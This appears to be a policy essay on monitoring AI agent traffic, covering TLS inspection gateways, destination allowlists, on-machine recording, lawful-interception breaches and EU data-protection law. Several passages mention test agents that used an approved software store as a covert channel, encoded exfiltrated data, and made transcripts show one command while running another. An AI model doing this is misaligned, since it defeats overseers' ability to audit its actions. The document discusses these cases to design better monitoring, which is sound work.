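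Many companies try to make inspection more tolerable by exempting banking and health sites. The browser normally sends the site's name in readable form at the start of the handshake. The gateway checks that name against a list and, if it finds a match, lets the connection through without decrypting it. Under TLS 1.2 the gateway could also read the site's certificate, but TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the gateway depends more on the name the browser supplies. Cisco's firewall has an exclusion feature called Do Not Decrypt, and Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists a memory-handling error in it from 2026.

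These lists are crude, since an exemption for hospitals doesn't protect an employee who writes to her doctor from a webmail account. But they work fairly well for browsing because a website's address usually indicates what kind of confidential information a visitor might send it. A company can exempt a few hundred banks and clinics and still scan nearly everything else for viruses.

### Agents are not employees with browsers

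In some ways agents are easier to inspect than employees, who may use work machines for private banking or medical matters and may resign if they discover the inspection. The customer often chooses the machine an agent runs on, the software around it and the route its messages take. The customer may not need a forged certificate, because it can configure the agent to address its model requests to the gateway. The agent then has a genuine TLS connection to the gateway, which makes a second one to the provider.

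The gateway still has to make that outgoing connection safely, which many of the older products failed to do. Agents can add another problem, because some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities, as Firefox does, and reject a gateway's certificates until someone changes the list. A developer in a hurry may get rid of the error message by turning off certificate checking altogether, which would leave the agent as exposed as the customers of the four products that did no checking.

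Credentials are a bigger concern. An agent typically proves its identity by attaching a key or access token to each request, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Browsers send something similar after a person logs in, but a website can periodically ask that person for a code from her phone. An agent that works through the night needs credentials that work without her. The law firm's agent might hold one token for the solicitor's email, another for the legal database and a third for the AI provider, and all three could pass through the same gateway. If the gateway records complete requests, its log will include a working token for the solicitor's email.

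A gateway should therefore remove credentials before it stores anything. It could also hold the real credentials itself and add them to outgoing requests, so that an agent tricked by a malicious web page has no key to give away. But this would make the gateway an even more valuable target. Nine of the 13 products that Waked and colleagues examined stored their own signing keys unencrypted, which suggests that a gateway may not protect other people's keys well either.

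Exemption lists work worst. In the law firm's case, the passenger's medical report went to an AI provider and a company that estimates compensation, and her diagnosis went to a legal database. None of these is a health site, so exempting hospitals and clinics would not have protected her. The law firm could add the AI provider to the list, but every model request goes to that provider, whatever the task, so this would switch off inspection of almost everything the agent does. Without that exemption, inspection would expose the report in all three requests that contain it.

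The firm could instead exempt particular kinds of work, such as all personal-injury cases, but someone would have to label each task reliably before the agent opens the first email. The exemption would also turn off inspection for the cases in which a leak would do the most harm. Or the gateway could look for medical details in each message and decline to store those it finds, but it would have to read the message to do so. Sealed systems that check messages without exposing them to staff are one possible solution. The address, which a company could use to decide what web traffic not to read, reveals very little about what an agent's message contains.

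### A gateway that controls destinations

A gateway can be useful without reading messages, though. In July 2026 the CNCF, a foundation for open-source data-centre software, published a design built from two widely used programs: NGINX, a web server that can also relay traffic, and OpenTelemetry, which collects records of what software does. The author had met someone who refused to put OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their network because "we don't know what that thing really does".

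In this design, every request to or from the agent passes through NGINX. Operating system rules drop all other outgoing traffic, so the agent can't simply choose another route. NGINX checks each destination against a list of permitted sites and blocks the rest. In the published test, the list contained only NGINX's own site and the search engine DuckDuckGo. OpenTelemetry records each request, and an administrator can keep these records as an audit log and compare them with what the user asked the agent to do. In the test, the model ran on the same small system as the agent, so prompts did not have to go to an outside provider.

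NGINX decrypts traffic coming in to the agent, but the design does not describe decrypting the agent's outgoing HTTPS traffic. Without that step, the log would show that the agent had contacted DuckDuckGo at 10:42, but not what it searched for. This approach protects confidentiality well because the gateway needs no forged certificates, collects no medical reports, and would still have stopped the law firm's agent from contacting the compensation firm unless someone had approved that destination.

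An agent can still leak a secret through an approved site. An agent limited to two sites could put the passenger's diagnosis into a search query, and the log would look ordinary. OpenAI's test agents used a permitted software store as a message board and a route to other systems. CNCF acknowledges that controlling where an agent can communicate doesn't make its decisions safe, and that the gateway itself needs protecting. A short list of approved sites also makes the agent less useful. A research agent can't do much with only two websites, but each site added to the list is another place for data to go.

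### Recording on the agent's own machine

If a customer needs the content of messages, it can record them on the agent's machine before TLS encrypts them or after it decrypts them. This requires no forged certificate and leaves the agent's connection to the outside intact. Durumeric and colleagues made a similar argument when they urged antivirus companies to reconsider intercepting web traffic, since an antivirus program already has access to the computer's files and the browser's memory. Local recording also covers the agent's work on files, which never passes through a gateway.

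BITS's objections to endpoint recording need to be reconsidered for agents. Keeping a recorder running on every employee's laptop is a lot of work, but a company that starts all its agents from one standard software image can build the recorder into that image once. If staff install coding agents on their own laptops, the company faces the same difficulty as the banks.

The objection about tampering is more serious. BITS worried about a broker who controlled the computer meant to monitor him, and an agent with broad permissions is in a similar position. At OpenAI, agents found ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. The recorder therefore has to run at the operating system level or below, where the agent can't tamper with it, and send its records to a separate machine that the agent can't write to. A transcript that the agent's own software saves in an ordinary folder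 doesn't meet that standard.

Local recording also puts confidentiality at risk, because it can collect everything the agent touches on the machine, including files that never leave it. The customer can reduce this risk by removing passwords and other secrets before storage, as EFF advised the banks to do. It can also keep the detailed record for only a short time, encrypted with a key that only an investigator may use, and use the gateway's list of destinations for everyday monitoring. For the law firm, that list would be enough to reveal an unexpected connection to the compensation firm, and an investigator would open the detailed record only to find out what the agent had sent.

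This works only where the firm controls the machine. If the firm rents a ready-made agent that runs on another company's servers, it can't install a recorder there or force the agent's traffic through its own gateway. It can see what its staff send to the agent and what comes back. For the rest, it has to rely on whatever records the other company keeps and agrees to share.

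## What happened when networks were built to be tapped?

Employers choose to decrypt their staff's web traffic, but almost every country requires phone companies to give police and intelligence agencies access to a customer's communications when the agencies have legal authorisation. This access, called lawful interception, has been part of phone networks for decades, and intruders have reached it several times.

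### From court order to police station

The main US law is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Congress passed it in 1994 because the FBI worried that digital telephone exchanges would make tapping slower or impossible. Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to pick out one customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities without the customer noticing. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, extended this duty to broadband companies and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

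A tap on a suspect's phone works roughly like this:

1. Investigators get a legal order. To listen to calls in a criminal case, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone is committing a serious crime, and explain why ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work. An order for metadata alone, such as the numbers the suspect dials, is much easier to get.
2. The carrier checks the order, and an employee enters the suspect's number in the interception system.
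3. When the suspect makes a call, the exchange connects it as usual and also makes a copy.
4. The carrier's equipment converts the copy to a standard format and sends it to the agency.

The exchange could copy anybody's calls. Only the list of numbers entered in the second step limits it to suspects, so whoever controls the list chooses whose calls are copied. CALEA therefore requires an employee of the carrier to take part in switching on each interception at an exchange, so that an agency can't do it alone. It doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key.

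### The prime minister's phone

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs how intruders altered the software in Vodafone Greece's mobile phone exchanges and gained control over which phones were tapped. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, supplied interception in two parts. One part copied calls. The other was a management system that let staff enter legal orders and kept a record of every tap. Vodafone had received the first part in a software upgrade but had not bought the second, so its exchanges could copy calls but it had no system to manage taps or keep a record of them.

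In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed hidden software that gave the copying function a secret list of about 100 phone numbers. These included the numbers of the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy. When anyone on the list made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones.

The taps ran for about seven months, until March 2005. They were discovered only because the intruders updated their software in January and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson looked into the failures and found the hidden code several weeks later. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed quickly, which tipped off the intruders before investigators could trace the prepaid phones. Vodafone had also failed to keep some records that might have helped, including visitors' logbooks. In 2015 the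 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy, but the public evidence doesn't establish who ran the operation, whether an insider helped, or what the listeners heard.

Mobile networks encrypt a call over the radio link but handle it in readable form inside the exchange, so the intruders didn't need to break encryption. They also didn't have to build a wiretap, because Vodafone's exchanges already contained one, but not the part that would have recorded its use.

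### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Nextgov/FCW's *At least 8 US carriers hit in Chinese telecom hacks* (2024) reported two months later that the intrusions might have lasted one to two years, and that the group had also compromised companies in a couple of dozen other countries. The group had accessed the communications of about 150 prominent people, including some linked to Donald Trump, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-authorised wiretaps. The number of American carriers known to have been breached has since risen to at least nine.

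Many critics blamed CALEA for the Salt Typhoon hack. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) relayed reports that the hackers got into the carriers by exploiting the wiretap systems, and EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, attributed the hack's success to those systems. But a senior FBI official said that the hackers accessed the wiretap systems but did not necessarily get in through them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had been exploring other parts of the network first.

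The FBI has an interest in defending wiretaps, but later findings fit its account fairly well. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a report commissioned by CISA in June 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. One weakness was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into the US networks. In August 2026 a House committee pointed to another possible opening, finding that the carriers' networks had routine connections to equipment and data centres that may have been linked to three Chinese telecoms companies barred from operating in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026).

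The government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems and data they had targeted when the Congressional Research Service published *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). In December 2024, a CISA official could not say with certainty that the hackers were gone. Many of the breached systems had also lacked proper logs of device activity, which must have made the damage harder to measure.

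So the public evidence doesn't establish that CALEA let the hackers in. Without wiretap systems, they would still have been inside networks that carry ordinary calls and texts in readable form. The wiretap systems made the breach worse because a foreign government could use them to learn whom the United States was watching. After the breach, as EPIC noted, the FBI advised Americans to switch from ordinary texting to services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the communicating parties read the messages, not the service carrying them. The FBI had complained about this kind of encryption for years.

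### The FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI found abnormal activity on one of its networks. Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* identifies it as the Digital Collection System Network, which is connected to the bureau's wiretaps and other surveillance tools. According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the Justice Department notified Congress that the affected system held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. The intruders had exploited the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet provider. The notice didn't name the intruders or specify what they had taken.

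Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach exposed phone numbers from a system that stores metadata about surveillance targets' communications (*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. On 4 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool to breach CIA and FBI networks. The summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* doesn't mention a wiretap system, so this may be a separate incident.

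The February breach shows how much harm metadata can do, even without recordings. A spy who finds her own number in the FBI's files learns that the bureau is interested in her, and her employers learn which contacts to cut off. In the Greek and Salt Typhoon cases the intruders attacked phone companies, but this time the weak point was on the side of the agency entitled to the data.

### Keys under doormats

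Someone tapping a network can listen to ordinary phone calls but cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages. By 2015 senior officials in the United States and Britain wanted companies to make such messages available to anyone with a warrant, which is known as exceptional access. In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists and security specialists responded that nobody knew how to give authorised people access without also giving it to others.

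Their first objection was that exceptional access would undo good engineering practices. Forward secrecy, the property that the banks disliked in TLS 1.3, works only if nobody keeps the keys, but somebody would have to keep them for the police to read today's messages next month. In many modern systems, the key that decrypts a message is also used to check that nobody has altered it, so anyone with a copy could forge messages as well as read them.

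Exceptional access would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Engineers would have to add it to thousands of products and test it with everything else, partly in secret. The keys would give attackers a concentrated target, because one theft could expose millions of people.

The last difficulty was jurisdiction. Once a company builds access for the FBI, other governments will soon ask for the same access. If a British journalist messages a source in China on an American app, it isn't obvious which of the three governments should be able to read the conversation, or who would stop the other two from reading it.

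The paper's argument rests on experience, and the Greek case and the later breaches at US carriers and the FBI tend to support it. If the FBI couldn't keep intruders away from its own surveillance data, it is hard to believe a promise to guard a key to everyone's messages. Still, none of this proves that every possible design must fail, and in 2015 governments had not offered a detailed one to examine.

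### What the police reply

James Comey, then the FBI's director, stressed that the bureau wanted access only with a court's approval. Police had long been able to search a house or tap a phone with a warrant, and he thought a technology company should not be able to create a space that police could not search even with one. Exceptional access would also be targeted, because an investigator would read only one suspect's messages. Without it, the police might have to resort to something more intrusive, such as hacking the suspect's phone or planting a microphone in her home.

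Warrants and targeting are good safeguards against police abusing their access, but they don't do much about intruders, the main concern of *Keys Under Doormats*. The intruders who tapped the Greek prime minister's phone, for example, did so without a judge's approval.

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Levy and Robinson, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's group chat. The suspect's phone would encrypt each message for the officer as well as for the other members. This came closer to meeting the technical objection, because nobody would have to weaken the encryption or store a master key. But the app would have to hide the officer, so users could no longer trust it to tell them who was in a conversation. The company would also need a system for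 adding hidden members, and anyone who took over that system could add themselves, which is much the same weakness as in the Greek exchanges.

The police also point to lost evidence. Some investigations do fail because nobody can read a phone or a chat, and the victims may include abused children. It is hard to say how often this happens. The FBI claimed for months that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly. *The Washington Post* put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower figure means many stalled searches, though we don't know from it how many cases collapsed as a result. The harm to investigations is real, but it is hard to compare with the harm from a breach that might expose everyone at once.

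### Apple and the EU's scanning plan

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what customers store in iCloud. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users.

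Apple avoided building a new way into customers' data by withdrawing the setting. But without the setting, Apple has the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data, including backups, and can hand over the contents in response to a legal demand. British users also lost some protection against everyone else, including criminals.

The European Commission took a different approach in May 2022, when it proposed a law that would let a court or independent authority order a messaging service to look for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children, even if the service used end-to-end encryption. The service could comply through client-side scanning, in which the app checks each picture on the user's phone before encrypting it. The app would compare a digital fingerprint of the picture with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images and report any match.

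This method leaves the encryption itself intact, as its supporters say. But it checks everyone who uses the service, so it lacks the targeting that makes a wiretap easier to defend. Whoever controls the list of fingerprints decides what the app looks for, and users can't tell from a fingerprint whether it represents an abuse image or a political cartoon.

The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted services from scanning orders. The Council, which represents the member states, was divided for much longer. In November 2025 it agreed on a position that dropped compulsory scanning and would let companies continue voluntary scanning. By the end of 2025, neither of the two bodies that had to agree on the law supported forcing encrypted services to scan.

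### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

A prompt sent to an AI provider is more like an ordinary phone call than an encrypted message. The provider receives it in readable form, so inspecting it there requires no new key or change to the encryption. Most of the argument in *Keys Under Doormats* therefore doesn't apply.

Vodafone's exchanges in Greece handled readable calls before anyone attacked them, much as an AI provider's servers handle readable prompts. The danger came from equipment that could select certain people's calls and send copies elsewhere. A provider that sends flagged conversations to reviewers has a similar capability. An intruder who could change the flagging rules might have the system copy every prompt that mentions a particular company. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring a second employee to approve any rule change and by keeping a record of changes where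 the monitoring system can't alter it. It should have both safeguards in place before it switches on the monitoring, whereas Vodafone had the interception capability first.

Provider inspection is also broader than a wiretap. A wiretap starts with a suspect and a legal order, while a provider's software examines everyone's prompts to find suspects. The police's arguments about warrants and targeting therefore can't justify provider inspection. A provider needs other reasons, such as its customers' agreement or its responsibility for what its own model does. The second reason has some force because the provider's model writes half of the conversation, while a phone company only carries what its customers say.

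Messages between agents are different. The operators at both ends can now normally read them, as the law firm and the compensation company could read the medical report. Suppose instead that the two agents communicate through a relay service that carries only end-to-end encrypted messages. If a law required the relay to make those messages readable, the relay would need a stored key or a hidden extra recipient, and every objection to exceptional access would apply.

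Such a law would also be easy to evade, which would leave honest companies with the weaker system. An agent that can write software can add its own layer of encryption in minutes, and OpenAI's test agents encoded much of what they took from Hugging Face without any product designed for the purpose.

When criminals run both agents, nobody at either end will cooperate with police, just as with human criminals. But a company usually runs the model behind at least one of the agents, and investigators can seek whatever text that company has stored. Criminals who ran their own models would leave no such records with a company, but they could also avoid a regulated relay. The police argument about lost evidence is therefore weaker for agents than for people, and requiring agent-to-agent encryption to be readable seems to do more harm than good.

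### An assistant in the encrypted chat

AI can also expose encrypted messages without a government order. Suppose the law firm's client messages the solicitor on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted app. The solicitor's phone decrypts the message. If she then asks an agent to summarise the conversation, the agent may send the text to its provider. A company outside the conversation would then have the message, even though nobody had broken Signal's encryption.

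Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, examined whether AI features of this kind are compatible with end-to-end encryption. They start from a strict definition, under which only the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message's contents. If an outsider learned even its first letter, or whether it contained a certain word, that would break the guarantee. The definition doesn't cover who is writing to whom or when. It also doesn't rule out a recipient passing the message on, which no technology can prevent.

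This definition is useful for judging inspection because it rules out partial disclosures that sound harmless. A safety filter that gives a provider only the label "harmful" or "harmless" still discloses something about the message, as does a client-side scanner that reports a match.

Knodel and colleagues conclude that companies can't train shared AI models on end-to-end encrypted messages without breaking the encryption's guarantee. They say AI features may process these messages, but should do so on the user's own device whenever possible. If the processing happens elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the system may use it only to carry out that user's request. Some designs based on secure hardware might meet these conditions, but an ordinary provider that keeps abuse-monitoring logs does not.

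They also recommend that assistants in encrypted apps generally be off until the user turns them on. A messaging company whose default settings give message content to a third party should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification. These rules fit an assistant that the messaging company builds into its own app, since the company controls both the default and the advertising. They fit the solicitor's agent less well, because her firm installed it separately and Signal may not know it exists.

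When the solicitor chooses to send one message to a colleague, she is doing what recipients have always been able to do. That comparison is less convincing when an agent reads every conversation on her computer and forwards them as a matter of course. Knodel and colleagues worry that encryption would then become an extra that companies routinely give up for convenience, rather than something people can take for granted. Even if the client checked that her own app was encrypted and her own assistant was off, an AI provider might still receive everything she wrote.

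## What does data-protection law allow?

The main European law on inspecting agent traffic is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. A gateway that scans messages and stores nothing still falls under it. The GDPR also covers a gateway that records only metadata, since the record shows whose agent contacted which company and when. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a website visitor's temporary network address can be personal data.

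The GDPR requires whoever decides to inspect messages to justify that decision, but it sets no limit on how many messages an employer may read. From here on, we assume that the law firm with the road-accident client is in Dublin, so EU law applies to it.

### Who is responsible for each copy

A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles that data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. The law firm is a controller because it chose to use an agent on the client's case and to route the agent's traffic through a gateway. The agent is software, so it is neither a controller nor a processor, and the firm is responsible for what the agent sends.

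The AI provider is normally the firm's processor when it runs the model, and Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to the firm's instructions. But a processor that decides what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use. A provider that keeps prompts to catch people who break its own rules seems to be doing this, since the firm can't tell it what to look for. It would then need its own legal justification and would owe duties directly to the passenger whose medical report it holds. The legal test is who actually makes the decisions, even if the contract describes misuse monitoring as part of the service the firm bought.

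The compensation company's role is less clear. If it is the firm's processor, it needs the firm's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, so the firm should have approved the second AI provider, which it couldn't see. If the compensation company is a controller, as an independent expert would be, the firm has disclosed the report to a separate business and must justify the disclosure. In both cases the firm has to settle the approval or justification before the report leaves, which is difficult if the agent picks suppliers during a task.

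### What the controller has to show

Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent won't work for the passenger, because the firm has never spoken to her, and it is a weak basis for employees, who can't easily refuse their employer. The contract basis covers only contracts with the person the data is about. Legal obligation is a good basis where a law requires the log, and public authorities have a separate basis for their official tasks.

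Most private companies that inspect agent traffic will therefore rely on legitimate interests. This basis permits processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person whose data is processed override them.

As well as having a lawful basis, the firm must comply with purpose limitation, which means it must specify what the log is for and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A firm that keeps a log to detect leaks would struggle to justify using it to compare how fast each solicitor works. To judge compatibility, the firm has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and any safeguards.

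Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Storage limitation means the firm may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the firm must choose a period and justify it.

If the inspection is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The firm has to describe the inspection, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. Processing health data on a large scale always triggers this duty. A small firm might avoid the duty, but one whose agents work on injury claims all day probably wouldn't. If the assessment shows a high risk that the firm can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before the inspection starts.

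### Security as a duty and an excuse

The GDPR also gives the firm reasons to inspect. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk. If data leaks, the controller usually has 72 hours to notify the regulator and must, if possible, estimate how many people the leak affects. A firm with no record of what its agent sent would find it hard to make that estimate.

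activeMind.legal's *Recital 49* reproduces the GDPR's own explanatory note on the subject, which recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The note defines security as a system's ability to resist accidents and attacks that compromise data or services. An agent hijacked by a malicious web page fits that definition well. A customer who asks a model to write a scam email doesn't fit, because the email threatens its recipients and not the provider's network.

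A provider can still argue that it has an interest in preventing harmful use of its product, but it has to make that case separately rather than simply appeal to fighting crime. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't generally claim the prevention and prosecution of crime as its own legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, discusses the ruling in its guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024). The EDPB accepts that a company may report a crime it happens to discover, but not that it may systematically collect data to supply the police.

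The guidelines also warn that "the objective of security cannot justify an excessive processing of personal data". They say that large-scale analysis of the content of communications, for example by firewalls and antivirus programs, may weigh heavily against the company. The guidelines are good evidence of how regulators think, though in May 2026 the EDPB still listed only the consultation draft.

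*Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), from France's data-protection authority, CNIL, advises employers on gateways that block websites and detect malicious files. A summary on the legal-news site Mondaq explains that such a gateway may decrypt TLS traffic and log browsing, which can help an employer meet its duty under Article 32. So CNIL doesn't treat decryption as unlawful in itself. According to the American law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the July 2025 draft of the recommendation advised employers to decrypt only sites that are not on an approved list, and not to keep the contents of web requests. *Check-list Déchiffrement de connexions web encryptées*, from privatim, the association of Swiss data-protection commissioners, likewise starts from the position that encryption is central to privacy but there is often a good reason to decrypt.

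An agent's customer can apply the advice about not keeping contents, but an approved list works as badly for agents as the exemption lists for banks and clinics. CNIL's recommendation also excludes tools for preventing data leaks and tools that monitor activity on individual machines, according to its summary of the public consultation (CNIL, 2026). A gateway that searches an agent's messages for medical details is the first kind of tool, and a recorder on the agent's machine is the second. An employer that wants to use either has to work from the general rules.

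### Reading an employee's messages

The best-known test for workplace monitoring comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose case law every EU country must respect even though it isn't an EU court. The case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for several days. When he insisted in writing that he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and soon fired him.

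The company had banned private use of its computers, and he knew it. Even so, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court's Grand Chamber ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and listed what national courts should ask:

- Did the employer clearly tell the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and how it would do so?
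- How far did the monitoring go? The court distinguished recording the flow of messages from reading their content. It also matters whether the employer took all of the messages or only some, for how long, and how many people saw them.
- Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading content requires weightier ones.
- Could the employer have used a less intrusive method?
- What happened to the employee as a result, and did the employer use what it found for the purpose it had given?
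- Did the employee have adequate safeguards, including one that kept the employer from reading content without prior warning?

The same questions apply to the solicitor and her agent. Her prompts are mostly about work, but people who talk to an agent all day also ask it about personal matters such as a rash or a difficult colleague. A staff handbook rule against private use wouldn't entitle the firm to read those prompts. The firm would have to tell her beforehand that it records prompts and who may open them, and it would need a stronger reason to read their text than to log where they were sent.

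The test helps outsiders much less. The transcript also included the fiancée's side of the conversation, but none of these questions is about what anyone had told her.

### The AI Act's six months

A second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, requires logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These are events that help people identify risks, monitor the product after its sale, or check how it is working in use.

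Article 12 doesn't require a copy of every message. Its most detailed logging requirements are for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, and who verified the result. Even these logs must include the input only if it led to a match.

Article 19 requires the company that sells a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for customers. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

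*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields that the high-risk rules cover. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The solicitor's agent almost certainly isn't, because the entry on justice in the Act's Annex III (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) covers systems that help judges or resolve disputes out of court, not ones that draft letters for a party's lawyer.

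None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments do not change the logging articles, but they do mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

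Some systems may never have to comply. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the rules apply to that model only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Agents change often, and it is unclear how large a change counts as significant.

The amended Act states that EU law on personal data and the confidentiality of communications continues to apply, so the six-month minimum is not a general permission to keep everything for that long. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That seems right for high-risk systems, where the controller has a legal obligation to keep the required events for six months. The controller needs a separate justification to keep those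 events longer, or to keep full prompts that aren't needed for the record of events.

Both retention duties also have an exception where other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. A national law requiring deletion after three months would clearly fall under this exception. It is less clear when the GDPR would shorten the six-month period, because its general rule on storage sets no fixed limit.

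### Three ways to watch the law firm's agent

Because the AI Act doesn't require the Dublin firm to keep logs, it has to rely on its own legitimate interests. Suppose its agents send 20,000 messages on each of 250 working days a year, and that its filter wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. It is considering three designs:

| | Metadata only | Content read when flagged | Full recording |
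|---|---|---|---|
| What the gateway does | Notes the time, agent, destination, tool and size of each message | Scans every message and stores only those the filter flags | Stores every message |
| Who can read content | Nobody | One trained reviewer | Any authorised investigator |
| How long records last | One year | 30 days, or longer after a confirmed incident | One year |
| Harmless messages in storage | None | About 400 | About 5 million |

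The EDPB's guidelines divide the assessment into three steps, and the firm has to complete and document all three before it switches anything on. First, it must identify an interest that is lawful, precisely described and present. "To find out whether our agents send case material to companies that shouldn't have it" would meet this requirement for any of the designs, but "in case the records turn out to be useful" would not. For full recording, the firm could cite the specific need to reconstruct a leak it discovers months later.

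The second step is to ask whether the inspection is necessary rather than just useful, which depends on whether the firm could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way. Inspecting metadata passes this test fairly easily, and would have revealed the unexpected connection to the compensation company. But it wouldn't have shown that the agent put the passenger's diagnosis in a query to a legal database that the firm had approved. The gateway has to examine content to catch that sort of leak, so the firm has a decent argument that the second design is necessary too.

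Full recording is harder to defend here, though there is a serious case for it. Filters miss things, intruders may go unnoticed for months, and Hugging Face's investigators could decode stolen secrets only because the company had kept detailed logs. A 30-day sample of flagged messages isn't as effective as a complete record. But the Court of Justice has also insisted that processing go no further than is strictly necessary. The firm would have to explain why a year of metadata plus a few weeks of content wouldn't meet its needs, preferably with evidence of how late such leaks are discovered, and most firms probably couldn't.

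In the third step, the firm weighs its interest against the interests of the people whose data is in the traffic. It has to consider how sensitive the data is, how the data is processed, what could happen to people as a result, and what they would reasonably expect.

The passenger has the most to lose. Her report contains health data, and according to the EDPB, data collected as a block is all sensitive if it includes even one sensitive item that can't be separated out at the time of collection. An agent's model request, with its accumulated context, is such a block. She also isn't the firm's client, and the EDPB treats whether a relationship exists as relevant to what people can expect. She might expect lawyers on the other side of an accident to read her report, but she would hardly expect the firm's security reviewer to read it, or a gateway log to keep it for a year after the claim has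 ended. The firm can't justify this by showing that other firms do the same, because a practice can be common in an industry without being something people can reasonably expect.

The client can at least expect her own lawyers to handle her email, and the firm can tell her how it checks its agents. The solicitor can expect some monitoring if the firm has warned her, but a notice doesn't settle the matter for either of them. The solicitor depends on the firm for her job, and if it records everything, she may stop asking her agent legitimate questions. The EDPB counts this kind of chilling effect as a harm.

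On this basis, the metadata design should pass, because the passenger hardly appears in the metadata as long as the firm keeps her name out of fields such as document titles.

The second design is a closer case. The software examines everyone's messages, but a person opens only about 20 harmless ones a day. A filter that looks for medical details will pick out medical reports, so those 20 will include a disproportionate share of the most private material. The design can probably still pass if the filter is accurate and the reviewer sees no more of each message than the check requires.

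Full recording will usually fail here, if it hasn't already failed on necessity, because it keeps the passenger's report and millions of other messages for a year to guard against an incident that may never happen.

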